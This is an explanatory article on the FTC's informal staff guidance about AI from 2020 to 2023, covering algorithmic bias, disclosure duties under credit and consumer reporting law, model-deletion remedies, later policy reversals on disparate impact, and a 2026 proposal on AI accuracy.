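# Elisa Jillson's 2021 post and the FTC's staff guidance on AI, 2020 to 2023

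## The posts, their authors and their legal standing

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces federal consumer protection and competition law in the United States. Between April 2020 and August 2023, with no general AI statute to enforce, FTC officials explained to companies how older laws apply to AI, mostly in short, informal posts on the agency's Business Blog. In April 2021, the staff attorney Elisa Jillson published one that drew wide notice because she threatened enforcement against companies that sell or use racially biased algorithms.

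A bureau director and two staff attorneys wrote the posts. Smith (2020) wrote *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* as director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, which investigates and brings the agency's consumer cases. Jillson (2021), who wrote *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI*, was a staff attorney, as was Michael Atleson, who began his own series with *Keep your AI claims in check* (2023). According to his biography, *Michael Atleson* (2025), he joined the Bureau in 2006, worked in its Division of Advertising Practices and wrote a 2022 report to Congress on using AI to combat online harms.

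The chair of the FTC changed twice over the same period. Smith served under Joseph Simons, a Republican. Jillson's post came out under Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a Democrat and acting chair. The law firm Wiley's *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement* tied the post to Slaughter's stated priority of promoting racial equity through consumer protection. Lina Khan, whom people most often associate with the agency's tougher line on technology, became chair in June 2021, two months after Jillson's post. All of Atleson's posts came out while Khan was chair.

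| Date | Post | Author and position | FTC chair | Main message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms* | Andrew Smith, director, Bureau of Consumer Protection | Joseph Simons | Be open about automated decisions, explain them, and check that they are fair and accurate |
| 19 April 2021 | *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI* | Elisa Jillson, staff attorney | Rebecca Kelly Slaughter (acting) | Test for bias and do not overpromise, or expect enforcement |
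| 27 February 2023 | *Keep your AI claims in check* | Michael Atleson, staff attorney | Lina Khan | Have evidence for what you advertise about AI |
| 20 March 2023 | *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones* | Michael Atleson | Lina Khan | Plan for fraud with your tool before you sell it, or do not sell it |
| 1 May 2023 | *The Luring Test* | Michael Atleson | Lina Khan | Do not use people's trust in chatbots to steer them into harmful choices |
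| July 2023 | *Watching the detectives* | Michael Atleson | Lina Khan | Have evidence for claims that a tool can spot AI-generated content |
| August 2023 | *Can't lose what you never had* | Michael Atleson | Lina Khan | Do not mislead people about who owns or made digital content |

### The laws behind the posts

Jillson named three laws that matter to developers and users of AI, and they cover nearly everything in the series. The broadest, Section 5 of the FTC Act, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in ..." (quoted by the law firm K&L Gates in *FTC Issues New Guidance*, 2021). Unfairness and deception are separate offenses with separate tests, and the FTC needs to prove only one.

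Deception is a claim, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Smith's example was Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. The FTC alleged in its complaint that the site used fake profiles of attractive people to get customers to sign up.

Unfairness does not depend on anyone having been misled. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions together:

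1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Jillson's example was a model that finds likely buyers for a product by considering their race, color, religion and sex, so that a company's advertising passes over whole groups. Both she and Atleson summed up the test as whether a practice causes more harm than good. This summary leaves out the second condition. A product that does more harm than good can still be lawful under this test if buyers could reasonably have protected themselves. Both also gave the full test, which is the one a court would apply.

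The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) is much narrower. It prohibits discrimination in lending based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. Smith wrote in 2020 that the FTC could use it against a lender whose reliance on ZIP codes disadvantaged particular ethnic groups.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) governs the data that companies use to decide on credit, jobs, housing and insurance. For instance, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a background-check company's AI-generated tenant score must send the applicant a notice explaining the right to see and correct the underlying information.

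### How the posts refer to one another

None of the three authors claimed to be announcing new law. Smith traced his advice to the FTC's 2016 report on big data and to a hearing on algorithms that the agency held in November 2018. Jillson cited the same report and hearing, along with Smith's post, which she called "business guidance on AI and algorithms." Under her heading on telling the truth about data, she wrote that "our guidance on AI last year" had advised businesses to be careful about how they obtain the data behind a model. There she reused Smith's example, the FTC's complaint that Facebook had misled users about facial recognition, and added a newer case. Her closing advice that companies hold themselves accountable repeats the heading of Smith's last section, though she introduced it only with "As we've noted."

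In February 2023 Atleson wrote "This message is not new" and told advertisers to take another look at the earlier AI guidance, linking to Jillson's post. He said her post was about fairness and equity but also, clearly, about not overpromising. That reading is selective, since overpromising is the subject of one of her seven headings, but it let him present his post about advertising as a continuation of hers about discrimination.

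In March, Atleson's *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones* reminded companies that the FTC had "previously warned" them about doppelgängers such as fake dating profiles, phony followers, deepfakes and chatbots. The word "doppelgängers" and the list of examples both come from Smith's 2020 post. In May, in *The Luring Test*, Atleson grouped the earlier posts by subject (exaggerated claims, the use of generative AI for fraud, biased results) and said he was now turning to unfairness in the design of products that influence people.

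In 2023, a staff attorney under Khan was still citing a Republican bureau director's 2020 post as authority. Such references show that the staff wanted companies to read the posts as one body of advice. They do not prove that the position stayed the same, because an author can cite a predecessor while changing the emphasis, as Atleson did with Jillson.

### What a blog post can and cannot do

Staff guidance binds neither companies nor the Commission. The commissioners have to vote before the FTC can sue a company, adopt a rule or issue a policy statement (such as the one it proposed in July 2026). A company does not break the law by ignoring a blog post. If the FTC sues, it must prove a violation of the FTC Act, ECOA or FCRA, and the judge can interpret the statute differently from the attorney who wrote the post.

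FTC staff sometimes state that their writing doesn't represent the agency's views. Lesley Fair, a longtime FTC attorney, opened her outline of advertising law, *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement* (2023), with a notice that it was the work of Bureau staff and "doesn't reflect the opinions of the Bureau or the FTC." Jillson's post had no such notice. The only disclaimer on the page concerned readers' comments, and she wrote as "we" throughout.

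The FTC encouraged people to read the posts as the agency's own statements. When Aspen Digital, a program of the nonprofit Aspen Institute, gave *The Luring Test* an award for its description of AI, the FTC celebrated the award on its blog and described its AI posts as "clear and unequivocal messages from the FTC to industry." In January 2025, in the last days of Khan's leadership, the agency listed Atleson's series among its achievements in *AI accomplishments* (2025).

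Outsiders mostly treated the posts as official FTC statements. MLex, in *FTC issues guidance on use of artificial intelligence, algorithms* (2020), classified Smith's text as an official statement. The campaign group EPIC, in *FTC: Racially Biased AI Violates FTC Act* (2021), reported Jillson's post as an announcement by the FTC itself. K&L Gates told clients that the guidance made correcting bias in AI a legal requirement as well as a moral one. That overstates a post's legal effect. Lenders already had a legal duty under ECOA not to discriminate. Outside lending, Jillson was interpreting Section 5 in a way that a court might not accept.

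Still, lawyers have good reason to study these texts. Staff attorneys open investigations and recommend cases, so a company must often respond to their reading of the law first. In The Conversation's *FTC warns the AI industry* (2021), the law professor Ryan Calo wrote that FTC staff "generally don't go rogue" in Calo's experience, and that a staff attorney who felt able to use such strong language probably had wider support inside the agency. Calo also thought so direct a threat was relatively rare for the FTC. The inference about wider support is reasonable, but it rests on a longtime observer's knowledge of the agency's habits, and support among the staff does not guarantee a majority of commissioners.

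By 2023 law firms were treating the posts as a forecast of future FTC cases. Holland & Knight (2023) used Atleson's February post to tell clients what evidence the FTC would want from a company that calls its AI product better than a product without AI. JD Supra's *Deciphering the Recent FTC Trilogy* examined the theories of liability in the 2023 posts, including the idea that a toolmaker could be liable for other people's deception without having intended it. Smith and Jillson built much of their advice around existing FTC complaints and settlements, which lawyers can look up and rely on in a way they cannot rely on the advice itself.

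### AMG Capital and the power to recover money

On 22 April 2021, three days after Jillson's post, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender, that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not authorize monetary relief. The section lets the FTC go straight to a federal court for an injunction, or order to stop, but for decades the agency had also used it to make companies repay customers or give up their profits. Within days, *DirectConnect* (2021), from the law firm Kelley Drye, discussed proposed legislation that would let the FTC obtain redress, and the proposal's limitations.

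K&L Gates, writing the day after the ruling, thought it cast doubt on how far the FTC could enforce Jillson's guidance. The decision changed the remedies the agency could get for unfair or deceptive conduct, but not the definition of that conduct. The FTC could still seek injunctions, as K&L Gates noted, and negotiate orders. Jillson had described one such proposed settlement with the photo app Everalbum, which had to delete its facial recognition models along with the data. The agency also kept a slower route to compensation under Section 19 of the Act, which it can use when a company breaks an FTC rule. Otherwise it must first win an administrative order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

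The loss affected some posts more than others. Companies can still face financial penalties for violating FCRA, such as the $3 million penalty that Smith reported against RealPage, a seller of tenant-screening software. But Jillson's post relied more on Section 5. National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 2021 the agency was arguing that Section 5 prohibits algorithms that perpetuate bias, even where ECOA does not apply. A company accused of knowing its conduct was dishonest could fairly answer that it had never heard this argument from a court. The newest part of Jillson's post therefore carried the weakest financial threat.

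### The removals of 2025

President Trump designated Andrew Ferguson as FTC chair on 20 January 2025, according to the law firm Debevoise in *The Federal Trade Commission Bureau of Consumer Protection* (2025). In March the FTC took down more than 300 Business Blog posts, as Wired first reported. Engadget, in *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* (2025), found no posts left on the blog dated between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025. Jillson's post and all of Atleson's fall inside that gap. Smith's predates it by eight months, and in May 2025 the FTC's blog list still included posts from the spring of 2020.

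One official told Wired that explaining what the agency expects of companies is "in some ways the most important part of enforcement action." Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* reports that another source raised concerns under the Federal Records Act and the Open Government Data Act. When the FTC's leaders under President Biden disagreed with older guidance, they left it online and attached warning labels, according to the same article. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reported that in August and September 2025 the agency removed at least three more AI posts by Khan's staff, including one in favor of AI models whose weights anyone can download.

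The FTC has restored some of the material. Hughes (2025), in *US FTC's guidance reappearing on website, COPPA enforcement emerges as priority*, found that guidance on children's privacy, health data and connected cars was online again by late April. In August 2025 the blog's index for March 2023 listed only Atleson's *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*. The page celebrating his award was still online in November. By June 2026 the FTC's list again included posts from 2021, though it is unclear whether Jillson's is among them.

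Removing the posts had no legal effect, because they had never bound anyone and the statutes they discussed stayed in force. The removals were not a formal repudiation either. The FTC took down Jillson's post along with hundreds of others on unrelated subjects, so its removal is poor evidence of what the new leadership thought of her reading of Section 5. The Bureau's current director, Christopher Mufarrige, has since announced a new guidance program that invites outsiders to point out ambiguities in the Commission's rules and conflicts between those rules and statutes.

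## When a biased algorithm breaks the law

In 2020 Smith treated algorithmic bias mainly as a question of lending law, and his detailed advice concerned ECOA. He also mentioned Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, but the FTC does not enforce it. He wrote that when FTC staff examine a model for illegal discrimination, they check its inputs for ethnicity or a stand-in for it, such as census tract. Whatever the inputs, they also look at outcomes, including the prices borrowers pay. If people in a protected group appear to do worse, the staff review the company's justification for using the model and consider whether a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same results.

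A lender cannot defend itself merely by leaving ethnicity out of its data, because outcomes count regardless of inputs. A rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group has what lawyers call a disparate impact, whatever the intent. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two ethnic groups apply to the lender in Smith's example, which bases its decisions on ZIP codes. All figures below are invented.

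| Model (invented figures) | Group A approved | Group B approved | Borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ZIP codes | 600 of 1,000 | 360 of 1,000 | 4% |
| Uses rent and utility payments instead | 590 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 4% |

The lender never asks about ethnicity, but where neighborhoods are segregated, a ZIP code reveals a good deal about it. With ZIP codes in the model, group B's approval rate is only three-fifths of group A's. Smith did not say how large a gap must be to cause legal trouble. The lender could cite a legitimate business reason, that ZIP codes help it predict who will repay. But in this example payment records predict repayment equally well and let the lender approve 140 more people from group B, so its justification fails. If switching to payment records had raised the default rate to 7%, the lender would have had a real defense.

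### Jillson's step beyond credit

A year later Jillson wrote that Section 5's prohibition "would include the sale or use of – for example – racially biased algorithms." Section 5 covers most kinds of business, not just the creditors covered by ECOA. By including sales, she put the developer of a biased tool at risk along with the company that uses it.

She compared her example of unfairness, the advertising model that considers race and sex, to the "digital redlining" that the Department of Housing and Urban Development had alleged against Facebook in 2019. She did not apply the three-part test to the example, and the result depends heavily on what the company sells.

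The FTC would first have to show substantial injury. Missing an ad for sneakers does people little harm, but those who miss an ad for a cheaper mortgage could overpay for years. The FTC has a good argument that people could not reasonably have avoided the injury, since they cannot object to an ad they do not know exists. The company might reply that anyone could have found the offer on its website, which is somewhat persuasive for products that people usually shop around for. The FTC would also have to weigh the injury against the benefits of targeting, which lowers advertising costs and spares people irrelevant ads. But a company could perhaps find nearly the same buyers from their browsing history, without using race or sex.

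Jillson's shorthand for the test, "more harm than good," leaves out avoidability. It also makes the test sound more protective of minorities than it is, because the FTC has to weigh harms and benefits across all consumers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that targeting saves 900,000 customers $2 each and costs 10,000 people in one ethnic group $100 each. The benefits come to $1.8 million and the harm to $1 million, so the practice does more good than harm even though one group bears the entire loss. Section 5 covers many more businesses than ECOA, but it can allow discrimination that a civil rights law would prohibit.

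Jillson never used the term "disparate impact," which appears four times in Smith's post. Apart from this difference, their advice on testing was almost identical. Both told companies to test an algorithm before using it and periodically afterwards, Smith to make sure that it "doesn't create a disparate impact on a protected class," and Jillson to make sure that it "doesn't discriminate on the basis of race, gender ..." Jillson may have wanted plainer English, and her examples of well-intentioned algorithms with discriminatory results suggest that she, too, cared about outcomes. But she left out Smith's questions about justification and alternatives, so she told readers that a biased outcome could be illegal without explaining what might excuse it.

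Jillson's advice on data was more practical than Smith's. He had told companies to ask how representative their data were, while she told them to address missing groups by improving the data set, designing the model to account for the gaps, and limiting where or how they use it. Even a complete data set can mislead, though. She gave the example of models that help hospitals allocate intensive-care beds to COVID-19 patients. If hospitals have treated patients of color worse in the past, a model that learns from their records may continue the pattern, and adding more records of the same kind will not help. Testing can reveal such a problem. Smith and Jillson both cited a healthcare algorithm whose bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FTC issues warning using biased AI could violate consumer protection laws*.

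Ryan Calo called the post a "shot across the bow" and saw in it a change in how the FTC thought about enforcing its statute. In The Conversation, Calo contrasted it with the 1990s, when the agency left internet privacy largely to industry. Calo answered the objection that nobody can define fair AI by saying that the FTC need only decide whether a business practice is unfair or deceptive, a standard it has applied for almost a century. But the FTC had little experience treating discrimination as a form of unfairness, which makes that long record less reassuring.

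Jillson's post fit the views of the acting chair, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. In *Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter on Algorithmic and Economic Justice* (2020), Slaughter warned about discriminatory algorithms more than two months before Smith's post appeared. She distinguished three harms: people may be refused a benefit, never see an opportunity, or get worse terms. Jillson's advertising example illustrates the second.

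### Whether unfairness includes discrimination

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas made a detailed academic case for Jillson's position in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They argued that most discrimination laws cover neither vendors of discriminatory software nor consumer products that work less well for some groups, and that the FTC could use its unfairness authority against both. They suggested that the agency follow its own approach to data security, which Section 5 doesn't mention either.

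Commissioner Rohit Chopra had made a similar argument in May 2020, almost a year before Jillson's post. He thought the FTC should use its authority over unfair practices against discriminatory algorithms because direct evidence of racist intent is so hard to find. He later called Section 5 a "gap-filler" for the sectors that other civil rights laws miss.

The commissioners first adopted the theory in October 2022, in a case against Passport Automotive, a group of car dealerships near Washington, DC. Passport agreed to pay more than $3.3 million after the FTC alleged that it charged Black and Latino customers more for financing and fees. The complaint included a claim of unfair discrimination under Section 5, separate from its ECOA claim. In March, the four commissioners then in office had deadlocked on adding such a claim to a case against another dealer, Napleton. By October there were five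 commissioners, and Khan, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya formed a majority.

Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson dissented from the new claim. Phillips objected that it covered no conduct that the conventional claims didn't already cover, and brought customers no additional relief. He thought its only purpose was to announce that the FTC had expanded its powers. In August 2026, the agency's current leaders took up his arguments and added to them in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*.

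The current commissioners argue that when Congress prohibits discrimination, it uses that word and specifies which groups it is protecting and in which settings. Section 5 contains no such list. Ferguson had ridiculed the idea that Congress passed "the broadest antidiscrimination law in American history in 1938" and nobody noticed until 2022. The current commissioners also accuse the Passport majority of treating the price gap itself as the unfair practice, instead of the policy that produced it. A price gap has no benefits of its own, so a company judged this way could hardly ever justify one.

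The argument about wording is weaker than the commissioners suggest, because the FTC has long used Section 5 against careless data security, which the statute doesn't mention. Their complaint about defenses is more serious. Under Smith's lending review, a company could win by showing that it had a good reason for its model and that there was no better alternative. The Passport majority didn't offer such a definite defense. It might have met the objection by challenging a particular policy, such as letting salespeople choose the markup on a loan, and weighing that policy's benefits.

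No court has ruled on the FTC's theory. In August 2024 the majority included the claim in a settled case against Coulter Motor Company, then left it out of a nearly identical complaint the next day against Asbury Automotive, which had refused to settle. Ferguson inferred that his colleagues did not want a judge to examine it. In the closest ruling, from 2023, a federal district court in Texas rejected an argument by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which also enforces ECOA, that unfairness language modeled on Section 5 bans discrimination. The ruling is a bad sign for Jillson's interpretation, but a trial court's decision does not bind other judges. The current commissioners make the same point about district court rulings on ECOA that they disagree with.

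### Rite Aid

The car-dealer cases concerned ordinary sales practices. In December 2023 the FTC brought a case closer to Jillson's subject, accusing the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition unfairly. According to the complaint, Rite Aid ran the software in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it had suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. A match sent an alert to employees, who might follow the customer, search them or call the police.

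The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-white ones. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, had used poor-quality images and had not tracked errors. Smith and Jillson had warned against most of these failures. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. It accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and had to delete the images it had collected and algorithms developed from them.

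The FTC argued that Rite Aid acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable precautions, and it treated the racial pattern as part of the harm. It could make that argument without treating Section 5 as a civil rights law, because a false accusation of theft injures a customer of any race. In 2026, when the commissioners listed the earlier unfair-discrimination complaints, they did not include Rite Aid. The FTC could therefore use the same approach against some biased algorithms even under its present policy, as long as the errors themselves cause substantial injury.

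### The end of disparate-impact enforcement

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing any law on the basis of disparate impact. The FTC soon dropped its ECOA discrimination claim against Asbury, explaining that it had no evidence of intentional discrimination. The CFPB then removed the language allowing for disparate-impact claims from the federal rules that implement ECOA. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had also concluded that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination.

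The FTC's own statement followed on 7 August, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. The FTC approved it 2-0 and eased some obligations that earlier settlements had imposed on Napleton, Passport and an individual formerly associated with Coulter. The agency will no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, or discrimination claims under Section 5, even where a company discriminates on purpose. That rules out Jillson's advertising example as she presented it. Smith's ZIP-code lender would now face an FTC discrimination case only if the agency could show that the lender used ZIP codes to exclude an ethnic group.

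The FTC's reading of ECOA relies on a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Inclusive Communities*. The Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions, and found such language in the Fair Housing Act. ECOA has no comparable phrase. Some district courts have nevertheless allowed disparate-impact claims under it, and a 1976 Senate report gives some support for doing so. No appeals court has settled the matter, and apparently no court has applied the 2015 test to ECOA. The FTC's textual argument is respectable, but judges may not accept it.

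The commissioners also argue on policy grounds that because almost every business practice affects different groups differently, companies that fear lawsuits will start making decisions by race. They add that investigators who lack racial data often guess people's race from their surnames and addresses, with high error rates for minorities. The concern about measurement is sound. But the lender in the invented example needed only a better way to predict repayment, not quotas. The worry about race-based decisions is stronger where no such alternative exists, and in those cases Smith's review would have let the company keep its model.

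ECOA itself has not changed, and borrowers can still sue under it and ask a court to disagree with the government. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that mortgage lenders can also still be sued for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and that the federal retreat does not override state law.

### The July 2026 proposal

A month before it gave up disparate-impact claims, the FTC proposed to treat some efforts to prevent biased outcomes as possible deception. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, required the agency to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published the proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months late.

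Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that a company may mislead users by secretly steering its AI system toward an objective other than giving accurate answers and doing what users ask. The theory rests on AI companies having told users, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim to do those two things. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices." Errors caused by the technology's limits do not count as steering, but a company may not misrepresent how often they occur.

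The FTC wrote in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that complying with state law is no excuse. The statement mainly targets Colorado, which replaced its original AI law with a revised one in May 2026. The FTC is concerned that developers can still be liable when their customers' use of AI leads to discrimination, which gives developers a reason to alter the AI's outputs.

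A developer might sell banks a credit-scoring tool as the best available predictor of default, then quietly adjust the scores to narrow the gap between ethnic groups and avoid legal trouble in Colorado. If the adjustment made the tool less accurate, a bank that bought it for its accuracy could fairly complain of deception, whether or not the adjustment was justified. But many corrections for bias do not reduce accuracy. "Testing and evaluation of AI systems, including removing bias, make systems more accurate," said Odette Williamson in NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. When a hospital fixes an algorithm that overlooks sick Black patients, for example, the algorithm serves its stated purpose better. Williamson's claim is not true of every adjustment, but it shows that the FTC cannot simply equate reducing bias with reducing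 accuracy.

Other critics object on free-speech grounds. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, deny that the government may make itself "the arbiter of truth." Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* warns that the FTC could punish a company whose model mentions slavery. That warning goes further than the proposal's legal theory, which, as Moriarty (2026) explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, concerns what companies claim about their models, not the truth of each answer. Moriarty, a former adviser to Khan, thinks a company could legally build a chatbot with a progressive slant if it did not present it as neutral. But the FTC assumes that any company offering a general-purpose AI system implicitly promises neutrality. Moriarty compares this to a theory the agency rejected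 in an earlier case, *International Harvester*, because it would have expanded the concept of deception "virtually without limits."

A company can avoid the problem by clearly disclosing that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones users would expect. According to Arnold & Porter, a line in the terms of service may not be enough, and later marketing can undo an initially clear disclosure. The firm's lawyers are unsure whether a company could simply tell users that its outputs comply with antidiscrimination law.

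The possibility of disclosure also weakens the FTC's case against state laws. A developer can obey Colorado's law and tell its customers so, which, as Moriarty notes, satisfies both governments. The FTC would then have to argue that the state law obstructs the purposes of the federal one, relying on a doctrine Ferguson called "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The agency wrote only that federal law overrides state law "to the extent it conflicts," without identifying a provision of Colorado's law that requires anyone to deceive.

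The public had until 31 July to comment. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and no final version has appeared since.

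## What companies must tell people about data, decisions and AI products

The July 2026 proposal rests on the law of deception, as did much of the staff's advice between 2020 and 2023. The staff wanted companies to be honest about how they make decisions about people, how they get their data, and what their AI products can do. Smith wrote most about decisions, and Atleson mostly about products. Jillson wrote briefly about data and products but left out nearly all of Smith's advice on explaining decisions.

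### Explaining a decision

Smith's most detailed example was a tenant score that a landlord buys from a background-check company. The AI model that produces the score uses criminal records and credit history, and maybe also social media use, shopping history or publicly available photos. If the landlord rejects an applicant or charges a higher rent because of the score, the FCRA requires the landlord to give the applicant an "adverse action" notice. According to Smith, the notice must identify the source of the information and explain the applicant's right to see and correct it.

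An applicant could use this notice to discover that the file contains someone else's criminal record, and have it removed. But Smith doesn't mention any requirement that the landlord explain how the model weighed the information. An applicant whose file is accurate might never learn that their shopping habits lowered the model's rating of them.

The background-check company has duties too. A company that compiles and sells information for the kinds of decisions FCRA covers may be a "consumer reporting agency," and Smith warned sellers not to assume they are exempt because they "do AI, not consumer reports." A consumer reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and must let people see and correct their files.

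Lenders have to explain more than landlords do. When they refuse credit, they must give the main reasons, and Smith warned that "your score was too low" is not specific enough, whereas "You've been delinquent on your credit obligations" is. He concluded that lenders must know what data their model uses and how it reaches a decision. A lender therefore takes a legal risk by using a model whose refusals it cannot explain, however well the model predicts who will repay. Smith did not discuss how to check that the stated reasons are the real ones, which is difficult when a lender uses a second program to estimate which factors affected the model's decision.

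A lender that refuses credit or offers worse terms because of a credit score must also describe the score, including its source and the range of possible scores. It must list the key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance. Smith wrote that the law requires "at least four" of these factors, but FCRA normally sets four as the maximum and allows a fifth if the number of recent inquiries about the person's credit was a key factor. A lender that followed Smith would at worst disclose too much, but the mistake is a reason to check the posts against the statutes.

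His last example, CompuCredit, involved a change to an existing deal. The FTC alleged that this credit card marketer used a behavioral scoring model to cut customers' credit limits. Cash advances and payments at bars, nightclubs and massage parlors could count against a cardholder. The company never told customers this, which the FTC treated as deception under Section 5.

Smith mixed legal duties with suggestions, sometimes under the same heading.

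| Situation | What the law requires | What Smith only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| A company rejects someone, or charges them more, because of another company's report or score | An adverse-action notice (FCRA) | Letting people see and correct data that the company collected from them directly |
| A lender refuses credit | Specific reasons (ECOA) | Being ready to explain automated decisions of any kind |
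| A lender uses a credit score against someone | A description of the score and its key factors (FCRA) | Disclosing the key factors behind other risk scores |
| A company uses an algorithm to change the terms of a deal | Not misleading customers by staying silent (Section 5) | Telling customers about any such change |

In one heading, Smith told companies to "explain why" whenever they use an algorithm to deny people "something of value," but in the text below it he cited a legal duty only for credit. An online store that cancels an order because its own fraud-detection model flagged the customer would be wise to have an explanation ready, but none of the rules Smith described requires the store to give one.

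Jillson reduced all this to one sentence on when FCRA can apply, and did not mention notices, reasons or key factors. She told companies to "embrace transparency," by which she meant openness to outside experts, such as publishing independent audits and letting outsiders inspect data or source code. Her example was the biased healthcare algorithm, whose flaw independent researchers found in data from a large academic hospital. Smith had cited the same algorithm when recommending outside testing.

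Outside experts can find a pattern of bias that no individual patient or tenant could see, but an audit does not tell a rejected tenant which record to correct. Jillson's suggestions were voluntary, and she left out many duties that were binding and remained in force. A company that read only her post would not have learned what those duties were.

### Honesty about data

Smith warned that secretly collecting audio, images or other sensitive data to feed an algorithm could lead to an FTC case. His example was the FTC's complaint that Facebook told users they could opt in to facial recognition when the setting was already on by default. He concluded that "how you get the data may matter a great deal." He did not discuss what should happen to an algorithm built with wrongly obtained data.

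Jillson answered that question with the case of Everalbum, which developed a photo storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum used customers' photos to train its facial recognition algorithm. The FTC also alleged that the company misled people about their control over the app's facial recognition feature and about whether it would delete their photos and videos when they deactivated their accounts. The proposed order therefore required Everalbum to delete the models as well as the data.

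Deleting a model is a stronger remedy than deleting data because a company can erase the photos it used for training and still use or sell the model. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until it recognizes faces well, and after that the model works without the photos. If the FTC had ordered Everalbum to delete only the photos, the company would have kept most of what it gained by misusing them. A company that also loses the model has to pay to train a new one with lawful data. Jillson said the purpose of the requirement was deterrence.

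Ordering companies to delete models became more useful to the FTC after *AMG Capital* limited its power to recover money, because such an order does not demand payment. The FTC used this remedy again in the Rite Aid settlement. According to National Law Review, the FTC joined the Justice Department and two other agencies in an April 2023 statement reminding companies that the FTC had made firms destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

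But Everalbum settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed model deletion over its objections. Jillson also didn't say how much data a company must have obtained wrongly before it should have to delete its model. Everalbum's case was fairly easy, since the photos came from its own customers and it used them for the purpose at issue. If a company trained a model on a billion images and had obtained 10,000 of them by deception, it would lose far more by deleting the model than it had gained from those images. Customers would also lose a product that the other images might have supported almost as well.

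### Promises about AI products

To illustrate a dishonest product claim, Jillson described a developer that promises clients "100% unbiased hiring decisions" from an algorithm built with data lacking racial or gender diversity. She wrote that the result could be deception, discrimination and an FTC case. Her rule covered claims made to businesses as well as to consumers, which matters because employers buy hiring software.

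The deception half of the example is much easier to prove than the discrimination half. The FTC can ask the developer for its evidence, without having to define a fair hiring decision or persuade a judge that Section 5 prohibits biased ones. Under the substantiation rule, an advertiser must have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a claim can be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true. No realistic test could support a promise of 100% unbiased hiring decisions. But the rule only covers claims, so a developer that sold the same algorithm without promising fairness might avoid a deception case while causing just as much harm.

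Atleson expanded this heading, one of Jillson's seven, into a whole post, *Keep your AI claims in check*. He mentioned bias only briefly and pointed out that some AI products might not work at all, whatever other harm they caused. *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check*, from the law firm Cooley, contrasted the earlier guidance on discrimination with the new message that products must "work as advertised." Atleson called false or unsupported claims about a product's effectiveness the FTC's "bread and butter," and gave advertisers four questions to consider.

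**Are you exaggerating what the product can do?** Atleson wrote that computers could not yet predict human behavior in a generally trustworthy way, which cast doubt on some of vendors' claims about hiring and security tools. He added that a claim is deceptive if it lacks scientific support or holds only for certain users or conditions. An accurate test result can therefore mislead if the advertiser tested the product on one kind of material and sells it for use on another.

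**Are you promising that your AI product works better than a product without AI?** Companies make such comparisons to justify a higher price or, as Atleson noted, to influence decisions about labor. They need evidence for the comparison itself. If an employer is considering replacing clerks with a program, a test showing that the program is usually right does not establish that it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks. Atleson told companies not to make the claim if adequate proof is impossible to get.

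**Do you know the risks?** Atleson expected companies to learn about reasonably foreseeable risks before selling a product. They could not simply blame the technology's outside developer or say it was a "black box" they could not understand or test. This point fits least naturally in a post about advertising, because a company can be ignorant of a risk without making any claim about it.

**Does the product use AI at all?** He warned companies that FTC technologists could "look under the hood," and told them that using an AI tool to develop a product does not put AI in the product.

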